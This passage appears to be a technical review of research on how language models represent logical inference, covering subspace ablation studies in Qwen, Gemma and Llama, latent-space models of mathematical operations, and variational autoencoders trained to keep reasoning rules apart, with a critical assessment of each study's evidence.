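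Ablation hardly affected the models' accuracy at answering factual questions, recalling words from a list, multiplying one-digit numbers, or naming a word's ink colour while ignoring the word. It also left their predictions for ordinary text nearly unchanged. Retention reduced accuracy on these tasks to chance or below and badly disrupted text prediction.

The damage from retention is less surprising than the selective damage from ablation, since one or two numbers per token can't preserve much of a factual question. The ablation result is more informative. The researchers fitted the subspaces only for retention, and removing a path that the model doesn't normally use should do no harm. The selective damage therefore also makes it less likely that the explanation is an inactive path, which can make a swap succeed misleadingly.

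The study reports no results for random subspaces of equal rank, but these would probably have little effect under ablation. A stricter comparison would be a subspace of the same rank fitted to another task, such as judging whether statements are true. The study also tried many layers, and the clean separation applies to the middle layers it highlights.

### A subspace for the labels 1 and 2

The same method gave a quite different result in the last layer tested in Qwen. Before ablation, accuracy on two-choice factual questions was about 80% whether the answers were labelled 1 and 2 or A and B. Ablating the rank-2 subspace lowered accuracy to 0% with the labels 1 and 2, but had no effect with A and B.

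The model had come to use the subspace to produce "1" or "2". Random guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, so the model must have either given the wrong label every time or stopped producing the permitted labels, which also counted as an error. The contrast was weaker in Gemma, which lost some accuracy in all answer formats.

This failure follows from how the researchers fitted the subspace. The fitting favors any subspace that preserves the choice between "1" and "2", and close to the output, the direction for the labels is enough to preserve it. This explanation doesn't hold in the middle layers, because several of the unaffected tasks also use the labels 1 and 2.

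### A verdict reached somewhere else

The middle-layer subspace could still carry only the result of the inference. Earlier components might determine that an argument is valid and write "valid" along one direction, which later layers use to choose the label. Keeping only this direction would preserve the answer and ablating it would destroy it, even though the inference happened earlier. In GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit, for instance, a head suppresses the wrong term before later heads carry the answer to the last token.

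The timing fits this explanation. Probes could decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen, just before the highlighted subspace, and by layer 24 in Gemma, shortly after it. One number is also enough to represent a two-way verdict, but it seems too little to represent the premises and the relation between them.

Other studies have found judgements in very few dimensions. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that account for over half of the effect on a true-or-false verdict. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models and could best read whether an answer was factually correct from subspaces of 2 to 8 dimensions. Using swaps, they located the effect in at most five dimensions. Bertolazzi and colleagues could flip nearly every validity judgement in Qwen2.5-32B with a single direction in late layers, but almost none in early layers.

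The control tasks don't rule this out, because factual questions, word recall and multiplication all require the model to choose or produce an answer rather than judge whether something is valid or true. The only reported control that combines deduction with a true-or-false judgement is a version of PrOntoQA, the problems about invented categories.

Removing the subspace and keeping only the subspace both hurt performance on PrOntoQA. We would expect removal to do this if the subspace performed inference, and equally if it carried a verdict shared by "valid" and "true". The drop from keeping only the subspace shows that this task needs something outside it, perhaps the intermediate steps of a longer chain. Chance accuracy is 0.5, and accuracy without intervention was 0.989 in Gemma but only 0.736 in Qwen, so the test is less sensitive in Qwen.

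Only 3 of the 59 sources of factual questions cover logic. If ablation lowered accuracy on these three by 30 points and left the rest unchanged, the overall average would fall by 1.5 points. Separate results for them would be useful because their questions ask the model to choose an answer instead of judging an argument.

Two simple tests would separate the explanations more directly:

| Question after ablation | If the subspace performs inference | If it carries the verdict |
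|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. True or false? | still correct | impaired |
| If the cube is little, it is yellow. The cube is little. What colour is it? | impaired | still correct |

The first test works only if validity and truth share a direction. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the two overlap substantially but not completely, so even if the answer is unaffected, the model could still have a verdict specific to validity.

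Kean and Boix-Adsera also plotted the arguments inside rank-2 subspaces. In Qwen, a straight line separated the valid arguments from the invalid ones, as we would expect if the subspace encoded a verdict. In Gemma, the arguments formed clusters that matched the four forms. This suggests that Gemma's subspace contains more than a yes or no, but a verdict with different degrees of confidence could also produce clusters. For example, if modus ponens scored 3, modus tollens 1, affirming the consequent −1 and denying the antecedent −3, the four forms would separate along a single axis that represents only how valid each argument seems.

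The clusters also don't show that later layers use the argument's form. The ablation in Gemma used a rank-1 subspace, so the second dimension in the plot wasn't necessary for the effect. Ablating the subspace only at the last token would help show where the inference happens. If that alone reduced accuracy to chance, the subspace would probably be carrying a verdict the model had already computed to the output.

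### A larger subspace for finding words

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, the model has to produce a specific word from a description, so a binary verdict can't explain the results. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-70B and up to 1,854 concepts. The conference version, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, calls the subspace "a functional mediator of inference".

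The researchers used a version of canonical correlation analysis to find directions that layers 38 to 79 share, and a shuffling test to decide how many to keep. This gave a subspace with about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. They didn't fit the subspace to the model's output, and they compared all of their interventions with random subspaces of equal rank.

To test whether the subspace can restore the answer, the researchers corrupted part of the prompt, replaced the subspace's contents with those from the intact prompt, and measured how much of the lost log probability of the right word was recovered. Recovery peaked at 91% when they corrupted the descriptions in the worked examples, 88% for the examples' answers, and 98% for the final description.

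Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all performance in most layers. Ablating it lowered the log probability of the right word by more than 1 in the most sensitive layers, cutting its probability to less than 37% of the original value. Performance did not collapse, so the researchers infer that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer. The evidence is therefore stronger for sufficiency than for necessity. Their ablation formula also sets the subspace to zero instead of its average, so some of the harm may come from removing a constant.

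Ablating the subspace did less harm when the prompt contained more examples. The more natural interpretation is that the model depends less on the subspace as examples accumulate, although the researchers suggest that it relies on the subspace more robustly.

Random subspaces had little effect even at 2,048 dimensions, a quarter of the total. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the method for finding the subspace favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Keeping 1,180 such directions could preserve most of what distinguishes one input from another, even if they have no special role in inference. A stricter test would compare the subspace with an equal number of the highest-variance directions at a single layer.

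The most specific evidence comes from transferring a difference between concepts. The researchers took the change in activation from one concept to another in one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace from a different set, and added it there. At layer 44, this raised the log probability of the new word relative to the old one by 17.1 on average, almost as much as a difference from the same set did. General damage to the model wouldn't produce a chosen word so reliably.

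But the subspace may carry the answer after the model has worked it out, much as the logic subspace may carry a verdict. When the researchers corrupted the worked examples, the attention heads that mattered were mostly in layers 17 to 40, while the shared subspace emerged around layers 36 to 40. So the model probably does some of the inference while it is building the subspace, and by layer 44 the activation may already contain the word the later layers will produce.

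## Training a model to keep reasoning rules apart

All the methods so far search a finished model that wasn't trained to give each operation its own subspace. Researchers can instead train a model to keep operations apart. They choose a list of rules, tell the model which rule each training example uses, and reward it for representing the rules differently. If this works, it shows that a Transformer can learn such an arrangement, but not that ordinary language models have one.

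### Operations as movements in a latent space

Valentino, Meadows and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this idea in *Multi-Operational Mathematical Derivations in Latent Space*. A latent space is a space of vectors that summarise a model's inputs, here with one vector for each mathematical expression. The researchers treated six operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, differentiation and integration) as ways of moving such a vector. For example, adding z to the premise u + cos(log(−z + o)) gives z + u + cos(log(−z + o)), while differentiating the premise with respect to u gives 1.

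They compared two kinds of movement. In projection, a linear layer receives the premise's vector together with a vector for the operation, and predicts the conclusion's vector. In translation, each operation has its own vector t and its own scaling factor for every coordinate, and training aims for:

scaled premise ≈ conclusion + t

Suppose the premise is (2, 1), the factors are 0.5 and 3, and t is (−2, 1). The scaled premise is (1, 3), so the conclusion should lie near (3, 2).

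This model has no decoder to write out an answer, so the researchers had it rank 24 candidate conclusions, four of them right. The wrong candidates came from applying other operations to the same premise in one test, and the same operation to other premises in the second. The table gives the mean average precision in percent, which is 100 if the four right conclusions always come first and about 27 for a random order. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads an expression one token at a time.

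| Encoder and movement | Against other operations | Against other premises |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, projection | 71.5 | 92.2 |
| Transformer, translation | 86.6 | 90.9 |
| LSTM, projection | 77.2 | 93.7 |
| LSTM, translation | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Translation makes the operations much easier to tell apart but the premises slightly harder. The predicted vector can also serve as the premise for another step. After six steps, the LSTM with translation still chose the right conclusion from five candidates up to 50% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

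Before any movement, premises were on average exactly as similar to the right conclusions as to those from other operations, in all 15 versions of the model. The two averages have to be equal whatever the encoder has learned, because each conclusion is a right answer for one operation and a wrong answer for the other five. The result is therefore less informative than it looks, though Valentino and colleagues take it as confirmation that telling operations apart requires an operation-specific movement.

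### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can also write out its answers. Its encoder turns a text x into a probability distribution over latent vectors, usually with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The model draws a vector z from this distribution, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the text from z. Training minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + KL(encoder's distribution, prior)

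The prior is a fixed distribution, typically a standard normal for each coordinate. For one coordinate, the KL divergence from it equals:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The penalty is 0 if μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 if μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. It keeps the encodings close together and somewhat blurred, so points between two encoded sentences usually also decode to sentences.

If the penalty is too strong, the encoder produces the same distribution for every text, and z carries no information. A language model can easily end up in this state because its decoder can predict much of a sentence from the preceding words alone. Zhang counters this in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* by repeatedly raising the weight of the penalty from 0 to 1 and ignoring the penalty when it falls below a threshold.

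### Why separation needs more than unlabelled text

Nothing in this objective asks the model to store the rule in one coordinate and the topic in another. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that fitting unlabelled data can't guarantee this. Suppose z₁ stores the rule, z₂ stores the topic, and both are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Another model could use these coordinates instead:

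a = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

b = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

a and b are also independent and standard normal, and a decoder can recover z₁ and z₂ from them exactly. The two models therefore produce the same texts with the same probabilities. But changing a while holding b fixed changes both the rule and the topic. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any prior with two or more independent coordinates, so separating the factors requires labels or further assumptions about the data or the model. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on images, and random starting points and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of objective.

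Standard disentanglement scores measure how well individual coordinates match known factors. One of them, the mutual information gap, compares the two coordinates that reveal most about a factor:

gap = (information in the best coordinate − information in the second best) / entropy of the factor

If the rule has two equally likely values, its entropy is 1 bit. The gap is 1 if one coordinate reveals the rule completely and the others reveal nothing, and 0 if two coordinates both reveal it completely. However, the gap is also 1 for both rule and topic if a single coordinate encodes both, even though moving that coordinate to change one could also change the other. Another score, from Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams, detects this case by checking whether each coordinate matters for only one factor. A third, from Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih, holds one factor fixed while the others vary,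 and tests whether the coordinate that varies least identifies the fixed factor.

All three scores depend on the choice of axes. If a model stores the rule along the diagonal between two coordinates, the gap can be 0 even though the rule has its own direction. The overlap measures used on pretrained models don't have this problem, because they compare whole subspaces. Zhang also avoids coordinate-based scores and instead measures how well classifiers can tell regions of the latent space apart.

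### Regions for roles and words

Zhang's thesis applies this to predicate-argument structure. It pairs each word with its role, such as "animals" as the first argument or "require" as the predicate, and proposes that the sentences sharing a pair occupy a convex cone, a region that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. The model is a VAE with a BERT encoder and a GPT-2 decoder, trained on short science explanations with role labels.

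If the proposal is right, adding the vectors for "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" should give a vector for another sentence about animals. Decoding points near the sum produced sentences such as "animals eat plants" and "animals produce milk". For some pairs of role and word, though, fewer than half of the sums kept the word in that role.

The plots of these regions show more separation than the original data do. Zhang drew them with t-SNE, which places points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. The original sentences formed no clear clusters, and Zhang attributes this to the small number of sentences. Clusters appeared after Zhang generated neighbours of each sentence and kept those with the same role and word. Any point will form a cluster when surrounded by near-copies of itself, so these clusters are weak evidence that the model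 keeps the pairs apart.

Moving between regions is a better test. Zhang trained a decision tree to separate sentences with "causes" from those with "means", then changed the coordinates along a path through the tree. The change produced "means" in 71 of 100 sentences, but that figure doesn't measure whether the rest of the sentence was preserved. In one example, "fire causes chemical change" became "fire means chemical change", as intended, but further steps gave "waste means igneous metal" and finally "fire is corrosive".

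To reduce the overlap between regions, Zhang added an invertible network that maps each sentence's vector to a new one, and trained it to gather sentences with the same word in the same role around a common centre. The plots became much cleaner, but a nearest-neighbour classifier improved only from 97.2% to 97.9% for the first argument, and from 91.1% to 92.2% for the predicate. An invertible map can't add information about a sentence, so the plots mostly show a tidier arrangement of information the classifier could already use.

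The clearer separation of rules may still help with control. On a path from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive", the original VAE produced the intermediate sentence "humans eat plants for food", while the new model kept "require" throughout. A summary score for path smoothness rose from 0.220 to 0.282, although an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.259.

### A latent vector for the rule

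For inference rules, the main study is *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, which Zhang, Valentino and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It covers three tasks:

- **Mathematics.** The model applies one of seven operations. Differentiating log(s/W) with respect to s, for example, gives 1/s.
- **Syllogisms.** From "all apples are edible fruits" and "all edible fruits are fruits", the model concludes that all apples are fruits.
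- **Explanations.** From "a scar on the knee is a kind of scar" and "a scar is an acquired characteristic", it concludes that a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic.

The mathematics dataset has 28,000 examples and the other two have about 5,000 each, according to the 2025 preprint of the same work. The preprint gives conflicting counts of the rules. Its text mentions 24 syllogism patterns and ten types of explanatory inference, but its summary table lists 26 and eight.

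The model has two BERT encoders. For each problem, a keyword search finds 12 similar examples that use the same rule. The posterior encoder reads these examples, including their conclusions, and averages their latent vectors. The prior encoder reads only the rule's name and the new premises. Training pulls the two distributions together, and also trains a linear classifier to identify the rule from the prior encoder's output:

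loss = reconstruction error + β × max(λ, KL) + w × classification error

Here β is the changing weight of the KL penalty, λ is the threshold, and w is the strength of the rule supervision. The latent vector has 32 dimensions. The decoder, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, takes this vector, the rule's name and the premises as input and generates the conclusion.

### Three places to insert the vector

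The researchers tried three ways of feeding z into the decoder's attention: adding it to every key and value, appending it as one extra key and value, and adding it to every query.

These methods affect attention differently. Adding the latent vector z to every key k changes each attention score from q · k to q · k + q · z, where q is the query. Since q · z is the same at every position, softmax gives the same weights as before. Adding z to every value just adds z to the output, since the weights sum to one. By the paper's formula, therefore, the first method can't change where a head attends in that layer. Adding z to the query changes each score by z · k, which differs between positions, so z can direct attention toward particular tokens. An extra key and value gives the head one more place to attend to.

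The table gives accuracy in percent. The rule classifier uses the output of an encoder that the versions without a trained prior lack, so these versions presumably have no rule supervision beyond the rule's name in the input.

| Use of the latent vector | Rule supervision | Mathematics | Mathematics with new variables | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned decoder) | – | 38.0 | 1.9 | 70 |
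| Added to keys and values | no trained prior | 52.9 | 2.0 | 34 |
| | w = 0.5 | 28.1 | 1.9 | 9 |
| | w = 1 | 21.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Extra key and value | no trained prior | 41.9 | 2.0 | 33 |
| | w = 0.5 | 48.6 | 1.9 | 85 |
| | w = 1 | 23.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Added to queries | no trained prior | 38.9 | 2.0 | 92 |
| | w = 0.5 | 66.4 | 1.9 | 86 |
| | w = 1 | 50.6 | 2.1 | 33 |

Adding the vector to the queries gave the best result on both mathematics and syllogisms. Zhang and colleagues suggest this helps the decoder retrieve stored information. That fits the algebra, but they didn't test it directly. For explanations, they measured only how closely the wording matched the reference answer, and the decoder without a latent vector scored highest.

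No version learned rules that work with unfamiliar symbols. When the test expressions used different variables, accuracy stayed near 2% for every version. A model that had learned to differentiate should do so whether the variable is called s or k. The preprint defines a rule as a memorised pattern of inputs and outputs and leaves generalisation to later work.

Strengthening rule supervision from w = 0.5 to w = 1 also made every version's answers worse on syllogisms and on mathematics with familiar variables, although the paper shows its clearest clusters at w = 1. The best syllogism score came from a version without a trained prior.

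The comparison with ordinary prompting is weak. With similar examples in its prompt, the decoder alone solved only 6.1% of the mathematics problems and none of the syllogisms. But it tended to keep writing examples after its answer, and the researchers didn't remove this extra text before scoring. Cutting off the output after the first conclusion would give a fairer baseline.

The researchers retrained the entire decoder so that its earlier training wouldn't constrain the latent space. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how pretrained models represent rules. They leave open whether a frozen language model could use such a vector.

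### Perpendicular gradients

Zhang and colleagues support their design with an argument from neural tangent kernel theory. The kernel is the dot product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = gradient of the output for x · gradient of the output for x′

The gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters, so K indicates how much a small training step on x changes the output for x′. If K is zero between examples of two different rules, training on one rule doesn't change the outputs for the other, at least for small steps. The paper argues that different rules will have nearly perpendicular gradients, and that each rule will therefore occupy its own subspace of the latent space.

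The first step is an assumption. The paper says it holds "under idealised training", with sufficiently distinct data and enough capacity, but doesn't derive it from the architecture or the objective. One reason to expect overlap is that adding c to an expression and subtracting c from it both require the model to copy the expression, so a training step that improves copying should help with both. Zhang's thesis adds that the theory assumes infinitely wide networks, which may limit how well it applies to real ones.

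The second step doesn't follow even if the first is true. For example, suppose an encoder with two parameters computes z = w₁a + w₂b, where examples of one rule have the input (a, b) = (1, 0) and examples of another have (0, 1). The gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. But if w₁ = w₂ = 1, then z = 1 for both rules, so they have the same representation in the latent space.

The measurements are more useful than the proof. Gradients for different rules in the posterior encoder's last layer were mostly close to perpendicular with w = 1. With w = 0.1, more of them overlapped, and the clusters in the latent space largely disappeared. So the supervision changes how the encoder treats the rules.

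The paper's comparison of layer types is harder to interpret. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers keep rules apart better than attention layers do, based on the average similarity between gradients for the same rule. But this measure would also be at its maximum if every example in the dataset had the same gradient, which would make the rules indistinguishable. To show separation, the comparison also needs the similarity between gradients for different rules.

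### Clusters and control

Much of the clustering by rule is built into the design. The prior and posterior encoders both receive the name of the rule, and the classifier then has to identify that rule from the prior encoder's output. The prior encoder could make this possible by copying the word "differentiation" into the latent vector without processing the expression. Hiding the name from both encoders would show whether they can recognise a rule from the premises and conclusions.

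An earlier experiment in Zhang's thesis comes closer to testing control. Zhang trained T5, a Transformer with a separate encoder and decoder, to draw conclusions from two premises and a label for the type of inference. Zhang then changed the label and kept the premises. Given "blacktop is made of asphalt concrete" and "asphalt has a smooth surface", the model produced "blacktop has a smooth surface" when the label was for property inheritance. When the label was for a conditional, it produced a sentence beginning "if the asphalt has a smooth surface".

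ChatGPT-4o judged 67% of such conclusions consistent with their premises and 63% in line with the requested type. The share that met both conditions could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. Some labels may also not suit the premises. The label for generalisation, for instance, produced "a blacktop is a kind of asphalt", which doesn't follow. The label still clearly affects the form of the conclusion, but it does so through the input text, which doesn't require the model to store the rule in a separate subspace.

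The VAE study has no equivalent test of its latent vector. The decoder also reads the rule's name, so it could take the rule from the text and use the vector for something else. By design, the vector's 32 numbers encode both the rule and the wording of the premises, with no division between the two. Rules can form clearly separate clusters in such a space even if changing the rule also disturbs the content.

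To test for independent control, a researcher could remove the rule's name from the decoder's text, keep the expression 8 sin(u), and replace only the part of the latent vector thought to encode the rule. The model should write 8 cos(u) if the replacement value comes from differentiation problems, and −8 cos(u) if it comes from integration problems. As with the cause and isolation scores for swaps, the operation has to change while the 8 and the u stay the same.
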